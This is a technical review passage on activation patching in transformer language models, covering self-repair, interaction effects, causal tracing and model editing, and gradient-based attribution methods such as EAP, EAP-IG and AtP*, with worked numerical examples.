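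$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02\times15-1.02\times0.5=-0.21$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The usual simplification treats normalisation as a common factor, which is risky here because the factor differs between the clean and patched runs. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation, or at least not patching in zeros, which change the vector's length most.

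A few neurons account for much of the remaining repair. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but on over 40% of the tokens where one late head had its largest direct effects, a single neuron offset at least 10% of the head's effect. In a similar test on a smaller model, the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt, and no neuron was among the ten most active in repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

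Backup heads may not be spares either, since Rushing and Nanda saw them copying names on more varied text without any intervention. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to copy names. One explanation is that both groups respond to the same signal, which the name movers, being earlier, usually cancel once they have copied the name. On this view, the model repeatedly corrects its answer, with later layers doing whatever earlier ones left undone. This doesn't fit every component. For example, later layers don't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads, although that observation is anecdotal.

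In some newer models, layers partly cancel each other's contributions even without patching. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

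Patrawala and colleagues found that in five model families, each layer's output is partly cancelled by the next layer. Patching a layer in these models also changes how much of its output is cancelled, so the patch's effect may be a poor guide to what the layer itself contributes. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, and much of the evidence about circuits comes from GPT-2 small. The study looked at whole layers, so it isn't clear how much this matters for individual heads.

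Circuit searches can still work despite these problems. Rushing and Nanda argue that a search only has to decide whether a component belongs to the circuit, not measure its exact effect. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so they still stand out after losing 70% of that effect. The argument is weaker for components near the threshold for inclusion, and it fails where repair is complete. Backup also resembles the OR network described earlier, so patching the suspected substitutes together, or denoising them one at a time, can reveal effects that noising only one of them misses.

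### Adding up separate effects

Patching one component at a time generally can't establish how much that component contributes when others change. For example, if patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5, the head's contribution may be different when other heads change too. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show why in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*

Suppose component A feeds component B. A normally outputs $a=1$, and B doubles it, giving $b=2$. One hypothesis is that the network's output is $a+b$, and a rival is that it is $a+b+(a-1)(b-2a)$. The extra term is zero if A keeps its clean value, because then $a-1=0$, or if B recomputes normally, because then $b-2a=0$. Every single-site patch meets one of these conditions, so single-site patches can't distinguish the two hypotheses.

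| Run | $a$ | $b$ | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Patch B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

The two hypotheses differ only in the last two rows, which show B's effect once A has changed. Under the first hypothesis, moving B from 2 to 5 adds 3 regardless of A's value. Under the second, it adds 3 when A is clean but 9 when A has been patched.

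Kadu and colleagues turn this comparison into a test. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when A's output is set to $u$ and B's to $v$, with 0 standing for a component's own clean output. The four-point contrast is

$$T(u,v)=\big[Y(u,v)-Y(u,0)\big]-\big[Y(0,v)-Y(0,0)\big].$$

The first bracket is B's effect after A has changed, and the second is B's effect when A is clean. If the two effects are equal, the contrast is zero. In the table, the contrast is $(8-5)-(6-3)=0$ under the first hypothesis and $(6-(-3))-(6-3)=6$ under the second. Ordinary single-site patching gives $Y(0,v)$ and $Y(0,0)$ but generally not the other two terms, because B is recomputed when only A is patched.

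Single-site patching leaves a larger share of the coefficients undetermined as the number of components grows. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients, but if each component's output is a linear function of the one before, single-site patches can determine only 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components, the undetermined share is 40 out of 56, or 71.4%. Trained networks don't fit this linear assumption exactly, and in 185 runs on three models, Kadu and colleagues never found that single-site patching missed a cubic interaction completely. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was over ten times larger, in mean square, under joint patching than under single-site patching.

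They then measured the contrast in the indirect-object circuit, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover as B. The exploratory analysis used 31 runs, each with 256 pairs of replacement values. In the median run, the root-mean-square contrast was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect, so the effect carried over closely. But some pairs had much larger contrasts. The largest in each run had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect across runs.

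A follow-up on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates used criteria registered in advance. The contrast had to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the name mover's full range of effects. All eight templates met both criteria. The first was lenient, since 0.10 logits is more than ten times the exploratory result. The second was less strict than it sounds. In the exploratory runs, the full range was a median of 6.47 times the typical effect, so 1% of the range is about 6.5% of a typical effect.

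Kadu and colleagues also planned to compare these pairs with control pairs, in which an early head with no known role in the task replaced the S-inhibition head. Most of the control contrasts were too small to distinguish from numerical error by the registered margin, so the comparison is unresolved. Because the plan required every criterion to pass, they still treat the whole result as exploratory.

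The test also leaves out the main connection between these heads. In Wang and colleagues' account, S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, and so what they copy. The experimenters blocked this route by fixing the name mover's output. They found that the two outputs combine almost additively once both are set, but the effects of two ordinary patches may not add up the same way, since patching the S-inhibition head alone would also change the name mover.

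The researchers also could not infer the missing measurements from ordinary patches. When they fitted a cubic model to single-site data and used it to predict the contrasts, its median error was 7.45 logits, whereas predicting zero gave an error of 0.010. Running extra forward passes to get the missing measurements takes little computation, since each pair of values needs only two.

### Finding a fact and changing it

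Meng and colleagues used causal tracing partly to decide where to edit a model. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer to a factual prompt. Causal tracing had pointed to the early and middle MLPs on average, and editing there worked well. The edits seemed to succeed because tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

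Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the relationship holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at various layers. One edit, for example, made the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect there.

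The tracing effect did not predict editing success. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where editors usually work, yet ROME could still change them by editing a layer in that range.

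ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when they made the edit resemble causal tracing by training the model to give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. Even then, knowing that a layer was early or middle was a better guide to the edit's success than the tracing result for the particular fact.

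Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where a forward pass carries information about a fact, whereas someone editing the model needs to know which weights can change the answer. A model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer may override what others contribute. The researchers don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and it may still help in choosing which token position to target, since ROME works better on average at the last subject token, where tracing found the strongest MLP effects. Their experiments cover short factual prompts in two models of at most 6 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently. Within that scope, a successful edit at a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there, because the same edit would probably have succeeded at another layer.

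## Estimating patching effects from gradients

Exact patching takes a forward pass for every component or edge, which rules out fine-grained sweeps of large models. In the 2023 write-up *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed estimating all the effects from one gradient calculation instead. Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly with the patch, and much of the later work deals with cases where this assumption fails.

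### One gradient for every component

Write $M(a)$ for the metric as a function of one component's activation, with the prompt fixed and all later components free to respond. Let $a$ be the activation in the run that receives the patch and $a'$ the replacement. Exact patching measures $M(a')-M(a)$. A Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

$$M(a')=M(a)+\nabla M(a)\cdot(a'-a)+\text{terms in higher powers of }(a'-a).$$

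Attribution patching drops the higher terms, leaving

$$M(a')-M(a)\approx\nabla M(a)\cdot(a'-a).$$

An activation is usually a vector, so the dot product multiplies the change in each entry by that entry's gradient and adds the results. For example, if $a=(1,2,0)$, $a'=(3,2,1)$ and the gradient is $(0.5,-4,0.3)$, the estimate is $0.5\times2-4\times0+0.3\times1=1.3$. The second entry has the largest gradient in magnitude but contributes nothing, because its value is the same on both prompts.

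To estimate the effects of noising, we run the clean prompt to get every $a$, run the corrupted prompt to get every $a'$, and do one backward pass on the clean run to get every gradient. For each component, we then subtract $a$ from $a'$ and multiply by the gradient. The same three passes work for every estimate because all the estimates start from the same unpatched run, whereas each exact patch changes the later activations and so needs its own run. The gradient for an early component accounts for how later components respond, because the chain rule adds up every route from that component to the output. For denoising, the version Nanda describes, we do the backward pass on the corrupted run.

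A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole procedure requires about as much as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 passes. Nanda therefore estimates a 30,000-fold speed-up, but concedes the comparison is somewhat unfair, because an experimenter could patch whole layers first and subdivide only the important ones.

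The estimates also add up within a layer, so an attention layer's estimate is the sum of its heads' estimates. This doesn't work across layers because an early head's estimate already includes its influence through later heads, so adding the later heads' estimates would count some effects twice.

Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the outputs of single heads, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream, which makes sense because the method assumes small changes. Nanda recommends using the approximation for exploration, then exactly patching the components with the largest estimates. Underestimating a component's effect is then worse than overestimating it, because an overestimate leads to one unnecessary patch, while the researcher may never check a component whose effect was underestimated.

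### From components to edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. Because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, changing any term by a given amount changes the input by the same amount, so every edge into a component has the same gradient. If $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of component $u$, and $h_v$ is the input to a later component $v$, the score of the edge between them is

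$$(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_v}.$$

In the two-layer network used earlier to explain path patching, the first layer adds 2 to the stream on the clean input 1, and the second layer adds the square of the resulting 3, for an output of 12. On the corrupted input, the first layer's output is 4. The gradient at the second layer's input is $2\times3=6$, so the estimate for the edge between the layers is $6\times(4-2)=12$, while the exact effect is 16. The gradient at the final sum is 1, so the estimate for the first layer's direct edge to the output is 2, which is exact. Adding the two estimates gives 14 for the first layer as a whole, while an exact patch gives 18, and the difference comes entirely from the squaring.

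For GPT-2 small and 100 pairs of prompts, EAP needs 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes to score all of the roughly 32,000 edges. Syed and colleagues averaged the absolute scores over the prompts and kept the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. They compared EAP with ACDC on the indirect-object, Greater-Than and Python documentation tasks, varying the number of edges kept. As in the ACDC study, they measured the area under the curve of correctly recovered edges against wrongly included ones. EAP scored highest on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with Kullback–Leibler divergence scored highest on the third.

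It is odd that an approximation to patching beats a method that really patches, and high accuracy does not explain it. When Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with exact single-edge effects on the documentation task, the scores explained only 27% of the variation ($R^2=0.27$), and the fitted line implied that the estimates were too large by about a factor of two. Some of the worst errors involved edges from the embeddings. As the researchers moved the value of one of these edges from clean to corrupted, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the total change.

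The area under the curve measures only how well a method's ranking separates the edges in the hand-found circuit from all the others. It doesn't depend on the sizes of the estimates or require running the resulting circuit. It gives every reference edge the same weight, even those that nobody tested individually, and penalises a method for finding a real edge that the original researchers missed. Syed and colleagues also point out that this scoring is impossible for tasks nobody has yet explained. So the result shows that EAP is a good, fast way to recover what researchers had already found, but not that it measures causal effects better than ACDC. On the documentation task, using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest worked better than EAP alone.

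### When the gradient is zero

EAP can't use the metric that Conmy and colleagues recommended for ACDC, the divergence between the patched model's output and the normal output. In an unpatched run the two outputs are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of 0. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at a minimum, so every edge would score 0. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

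A simple example of this failure is $M(a)=a^2$. Patching $a$ from 0 to 1 changes the metric from 0 to 1, a true effect of 1. The gradient is $2a$, which is 0 at the starting point, so the estimate is $0\times(1-0)=0$. Patching from 1 to 0 instead overestimates the size of the effect. The true effect is $-1$, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is $2\times(0-1)=-2$. The formula is accurate for very small changes in both cases, but it fails over the full distance because it uses only the gradient at the starting point, and the gradient changes between 0 and 1.

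In a transformer, a common cause is the softmax, the function that converts a head's attention scores into weights that sum to 1. If a head can attend to two tokens and the first token's score is higher by $d$, the first token's weight is

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad\frac{ds}{dd}=s(1-s).$$

With $d=8$, the weight is 0.9997 and the gradient is about 0.0003. The softmax is *saturated*, so small changes in the score hardly affect the weight. If a patch lowers $d$ to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of about $-0.5$, but the gradient predicts $-0.003$, which is too small by a factor of nearly 200. If a patch instead raises $d$ from 0 to 8, the gradient at $d=0$ is 0.25, so the predicted rise is $0.25\times8=2$, although the weight can rise by only 0.5.

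Kramár and colleagues saw many such false negatives among queries and keys in Pythia-12B. They reduced the number by recomputing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model.

A small gradient does not always mean that the estimate is wrong. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the gradient for the attention score $q_j$ of token $j$ as

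$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial q_j}=s_j\sum_{k\ne j}s_k(g_j-g_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the weight on token $k$ and $g_k$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. The gradient is close to zero if one token has nearly all the weight, as in the saturated case. It is also zero if two tokens have a weight of 0.5 each and supply the same information, since then $g_j=g_k$. Lowering one token's score moves weight to the other and leaves the output unchanged, so exact patching of either score would also give 0. Here the estimate is correct, and what misses the tokens' importance is patching them one at a time, as in the OR network.

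### Averaging gradients along a path

The remedy for a misleading gradient at one end is to measure the slope along the way. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$M(a')-M(a)=\int_0^1\nabla M\big(a+t(a'-a)\big)\cdot(a'-a)\,dt.$$

The exact effect equals the change in the activation times the average gradient along the straight line from $a$ to $a'$. For $a^2$, the gradient rises steadily from 0 to 2 along the line, so its average is 1 and the estimate is exact. This technique, called integrated gradients, was already used to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output.

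Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG. They approximate the average with $m$ points on the line, usually five, spaced evenly from near the corrupted end up to and including the clean end. *What Drives Representation Steering?*, a 2026 study of how steering changes refusals, instead takes the gradient at the middle of each interval. This makes the error shrink with the square of the number of points and needs no extra computation. The table applies each scheme to $a^2$, treating the first value as clean:

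| Where the gradient comes from | From 0 to 1 | From 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | 1 | −1 |
| Clean end only (EAP) | 0 | −2 |
| Five points, including the clean end (EAP-IG) | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Five midpoints | 1 | −1 |
| Average of the two ends | 1 | −1 |

The last two rows are exact only because the gradient of $a^2$ changes at a constant rate.

Moving each activation along its own line would require a separate set of runs for every component or, at best, every layer. EAP-IG avoids this by blending the clean and corrupted input embeddings and running the whole network on each blend. With five blends, it needs about five times as much computation as EAP, however deep the model is. It also works with the divergence metric, because the output on a blended input differs from the clean output, so the gradient is no longer zero.

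But blending the inputs changes what the score measures. Suppose $M=ab$, where $a$ and $b$ both move from 0 to 1 as the input changes from clean to corrupted. Patching either one alone has no effect, because the other is still 0. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, which averages $\tfrac12$ along the blended path, so with many steps EAP-IG gives $a$ a score of $\tfrac12$. It gives $b$ the same score, and the two add up to 1, the effect of patching both. EAP-IG therefore doesn't converge on the single-site effect, even with unlimited steps. In this case its scores are arguably more useful for finding a circuit, because they detect two components that single-site patching would miss.

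### Matching the reference circuit without working

Hanna and colleagues judged the methods mainly by faithfulness. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, they used each method's scores to build circuits of between 30 and 2,000 edges and replaced the values on all other edges with corrupted ones. A faithfulness of 0 matches the model's performance on the corrupted prompts, and 1 matches its performance on the clean ones. They also built circuits from exact single-edge patching, which show how well EAP would do if its estimates had no error.

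EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task when both used the task's own metric. The gap in faithfulness was about 0.1 for small Greater-Than circuits and at least 0.2 for a task about capital cities. It was largest on subject-verb agreement and on naming the category something belongs to. On the agreement task, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. EAP had missed an edge essential to the task, from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, and had selected many heads without any edges into them. Removing these disconnected heads left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty.

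On the indirect-object task, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with the logit difference, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8. But on the category task, EAP-IG with divergence eventually reached full faithfulness and exact patching did not. As the product example would suggest, exact scores for separate edges therefore don't guarantee the best circuit.

More accurate estimates don't fully explain EAP-IG's advantage. Its average error was only slightly smaller than EAP's, and not on every task. EAP's ranking of all edges agreed better with exact patching than EAP-IG's did. But EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the exact effects, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, and they generally agreed better with exact patching about the top 50 edges. Those edges probably matter most, since nearly all the others are irrelevant to the task.

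Precise integration doesn't seem to matter much either. Three steps gave about the same faithfulness as 50, and averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted ends did as well as EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement. Much of the benefit therefore comes from not relying on the clean end alone.

Hanna and colleagues then compared faithfulness with overlap, the share of components or edges that two circuits have in common. They took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found indirect-object circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, and that of the corresponding Greater-Than circuit was only 51%. A circuit with nearly all the right components can still fail because it lacks a crucial edge, such as the one into the first MLP layer, and overlap weights that edge the same as any other.

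Overlap is also symmetric, whereas one circuit may be able to do another's task without the reverse being true. The circuits for categories and for capital cities had an overlap of 0.58, measured as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital-city task, but the capital-city circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 across all pairs of tasks, but this depends partly on easy cases in which the circuits are almost the same or almost completely different.

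These results are a good reason to run a circuit before trusting a high overlap score, but they don't show that faithfulness is sufficient. Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG's best category circuit may have scored well on faithfulness because it missed components that work against the right answer.

### Changing the path

Many sample points on a straight path can contribute little to the estimate because the gradient there is nearly zero. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found this over the first and last fifths of the path for one indirect-object edge. Their method, EAP-GP, instead builds the path step by step, each time moving in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted input. Like EAP-IG, it then averages the gradients along the path and multiplies the average by the difference in activation.

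On the indirect-object task, circuits that kept 2.5% of the edges in GPT-2 small had a faithfulness of 56.9% with EAP, 62.4% with EAP-IG and 80.1% with EAP-GP. The three methods took about 13, 50 and 233 seconds, respectively. On Greater-Than, where EAP already scored 96.3%, EAP-GP reached 99.8% but again took more than four times as long as EAP-IG.

It's less clear that EAP-GP estimates patching effects better. The metric really does change little along a flat stretch, so including one doesn't make the integral wrong. For a single activation, the integral is the same along any path from $a$ to $a'$, provided that each gradient is multiplied by the path's own small step at that point. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average gradient by the overall difference, which is correct for a straight path but generally not for a curved one. Using more steps won't remove this error, and in some of the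 experiments, using more than five lowered faithfulness. The case for EAP-GP therefore depends on the circuits it finds. *CircuitKIT* (2026), the software by Seth and colleagues mentioned earlier, offers EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP so that users can compare the results.

### Changing the backward pass

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) keeps EAP's single backward pass but changes its rules, replacing the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. In the version tested on GPT-2, the backward pass treats the factor by which normalisation rescales the stream and part of the MLP's nonlinear function as constants.

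That function, GELU, multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An ordinary gradient includes the effect of $x$ on $\Phi(x)$, but RelP's coefficient is just $\Phi(x)$. RelP therefore follows the line from the current point to the origin instead of the tangent. If a patch changes $x$ from 2 to 0, the output falls by 1.95. RelP also estimates 1.95, while the gradient estimates 2.17. If the patch changes $x$ from 0 to 2, both methods estimate a rise of 1, about half the true value. RelP's rule is more accurate for some patches, but it isn't exact in general.

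Halving the gradient for products has a similar limitation. Edin and colleagues give the example of a query $4X$ and a key $5X$ that both depend on the same input. At $X=3$, their product is $12\times15=180$, so setting $X$ to 0 lowers it by 180. The gradient estimate is 360, because it counts the full effect once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient gives the right answer. It also corrects the estimate for $a^2$ when the patch is from 1 to 0, but the estimate for a patch from 0 to 1 is still 0 instead of 1. RelP halves the gradient for models whose MLPs multiply two signals, such as Qwen2 and Gemma 2.

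Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The table gives the correlations for three of their eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

| What is patched | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753, 0.968 | 0.740, 0.853 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.395, 0.569 |
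| MLP outputs | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.471, 0.622 |

RelP greatly improved the estimates for MLPs in the GPT-2 models, but ordinary gradients were slightly better for attention in GPT-2 small. RelP's correlations were much lower for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the near-perfect results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the estimates are the right size, since doubling them all would leave the correlation unchanged. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching, but researchers have to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

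Edin and colleagues also change the backward pass, but they aim to approximate the effect of patching several attention scores together. Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), calculates the softmax's gradient as though the attention weights were more evenly spread. This is meant to stop two tokens with the same information from hiding each other's importance. GIM can therefore disagree with exact single-site patching even when it works as intended. Other researchers still try to estimate the effects of single-site patching, but correct the ordinary estimate afterwards. *When Attribution Patching Lies* does this with second derivatives, and Zhang, Zheng and Wang use a few exact patches.

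## Checking the estimates against exact patching

Researchers check gradient estimates in two ways. They can compare each estimate with the exact effect of patching the same component. They can also keep the components or edges with the highest estimates, patch all the others in one run, and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. A method can pass one check and fail the other, because even exact single-site effects don't determine what happens when many components change at once.

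### Comparing estimates one component at a time

How closely the estimates match exact patching depends on the measure. Relative error compares the sizes of the estimates and the exact effects. Rank correlation compares the two full orderings, and top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ largest exact effects that are also among the $k$ largest estimates. Suppose one of 144 heads ranks 7th by exact effect but 27th by estimate, and the rest keep their order. Only 20 of the 10,296 pairs of heads change order, so Kendall's $\tau$, a common rank correlation, is still 0.996, but the head is missing from the top 20 estimates.

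Kramár and colleagues based their comparison on the workflow that Nanda recommends, in which a researcher estimates every effect and then patches components exactly, starting with the largest estimates. They call the exact patching verification. They counted the forward passes needed to verify the $K$ components with the largest true effects, including the compute used for the estimates. If the third most important component has the 400th largest estimate, verifying the top three takes 400 patches.

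The tests used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and treated each neuron or part of an attention head at each token position as a separate component. Attribution patching needed fewer passes overall than patching components in random order, in blocks or in random subsets. It did only slightly worse on two unrelated passages of text than on carefully matched prompts. Finding 90% of the top components took fewer passes than finding all of them, so a small minority of bad underestimates accounted for much of the work.

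Some of these underestimates came from saturated attention, as described earlier, and others came from effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron directly raises the metric by 1.00 but lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is $1.00-0.99=0.01$, which is 90% below the true total.

To counter this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, recompute the estimate, and average the absolute values. They call this GradDrop. In a 24-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the neuron's indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other 22 gives 0.01. They divide the sum by 23 instead of 24 because the neuron's own layer adds nothing to it, so the result is $1.22/23\approx0.05$. This is half the true effect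 but five times the original estimate, so the neuron ranks higher.

AtP\* combines GradDrop with the exact softmax calculation. The softmax step takes less compute than two forward passes, while GradDrop needs up to one extra backward pass per layer. On one factual prompt pair, the softmax step accounted for most of the improvement in attention components, and GradDrop recovered the neurons that the original method had underestimated most. GradDrop helped less with averages over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

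### How large could a missed effect be?

AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also devised a way to put an upper bound on how important the missed ones could be. They set aside the components with the highest estimates and patch random subsets of the rest, including each component with a fixed probability $p$. If effects roughly add up, they can estimate a component's own effect as the average effect of the subsets that include it minus the average effect of those that don't.

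Suppose the averages are 0.50 with the component and 0.46 without it, and the standard error of the difference is 0.02. The estimated effect is 0.04, and a one-sided 99% upper bound is about $0.04+2.33\times0.02\approx0.09$. The bound for all the unverified components is the highest of their individual bounds. Kramár and colleagues tried this on the components outside AtP\*'s top 1,024. In one test, they found the largest missed component fairly early in the sampling. In another, where AtP\* had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling as they drew more samples.

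The bound depends on the assumption that effects add up, but the errors can be informative when they don't. In the earlier OR network, noising $a$ or $b$ alone has no effect. But a random subset that contains $a$ also contains $b$ with probability $p$, and patching both lowers the output by 1. Subset sampling therefore gives each component an effect of size $p$. This estimate of the single-site effect is wrong, but it reveals a dependence that single-site patching misses.

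### Adding the second-order term

Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang tried to correct the estimates directly in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (June 2026). If $\delta=a'-a$ is the change in an activation, the exact effect is

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{remainder}.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation's entries. It describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Attribution patching uses only the first term, and Zhang and Wang add the second. They compute $H\delta$ without building the full matrix by taking the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$, which is a single number, and differentiating it. For the earlier example $M=a^2$, the second term is 1 in either direction, and adding it makes both estimates exact. The estimate for patching $a$ from 0 to 1 becomes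 1 instead of 0, and the estimate for patching it from 1 to 0 becomes −1 instead of −2.

The remainder can grow with the cube of the change, so one correction may not be enough for a large patch. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the patch into $K$ equal steps, apply the corrected formula at the start of each, and add the results. This reduces their bound on the error by a factor of $K^2$. The table shows the results for the attention head discussed earlier, which chooses between two tokens, where $d$ is again the first token's lead in attention score.

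| Patch | Exact change in weight | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ from 8 to 0 | −0.50 | −0.003 | −0.013 | −0.48 |
| $d$ from 2 to −6 | −0.88 | −0.84 | −3.40 | −0.91 |

In the first row, the starting point is so saturated that the second derivative is almost as small as the gradient, and one correction barely helps. In the second row, the gradient estimate is nearly right, and one correction makes it almost four times too large. Five steps work well in both cases.

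The second derivatives have to take the rest of the network into account. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation ($r=0.04$) between these derivatives and the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, which would be easier to use. Corrections based on this local curvature gave errors above 750%.

The main measure of success was top-5 relative error, which is the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects. The table gives some of the results for attention heads, including a comparison with integrated gradients. This version of integrated gradients moves each head along its own path, unlike EAP-IG, which changes the whole input at once.

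| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | not run |

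On GPT-2 small, five steps removed most of the error. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to unusually large changes in activation. Five steps reversed this increase but left the error only slightly lower than with the plain gradient.

Curvature may not explain all of the remaining error. With enough points, integrated gradients along a head's own path should converge on the exact patching effect. But on that Pythia task, the error was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35. The estimates and the exact measurements may differ in some other way, such as how the code sets up the two calculations. The same may be true of the factual tasks, where every method left errors above 30%.

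Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small shows how an estimation error can affect a circuit. It had the 7th largest exact effect on the indirect-object task, 0.765, but its estimate was only 0.174, which ranked 27th. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. Across all 144 heads, the corrections increased the top-20 overlap from 95% to 100%, but Kendall's $\tau$ barely changed, from 0.568 to 0.567, so the rank correlation alone would not have shown the improvement.

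### Deciding which estimates to trust

To identify bad estimates without exact patching, Zhang and Wang compare the second-order term with the original estimate:

$$\tilde R=\frac{\big|\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta\big|}{\big|\nabla M\cdot\delta\big|}.$$

For head 4.11, this reliability score is $(0.404-0.174)/0.174=1.32$, so the correction is larger than the estimate it corrects. They suggest flagging components that score above 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

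Zhang and Wang recommend estimating every effect, flagging the unreliable estimates and correcting only those. However, the numerator of the score used for flagging is the correction itself, so anyone who has computed the score can apply the correction without extra compute. Flagging therefore saves work only if the next step takes more compute, such as a five-step correction or an exact patch.

For a single component, an exact patch needs one forward pass, while the correction needs a forward pass and two backward passes, or about five times as much computation. Zhang and Wang stress that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B. That method needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt, but exact patching of the same 1,024 heads needs only 1,024 forward passes.

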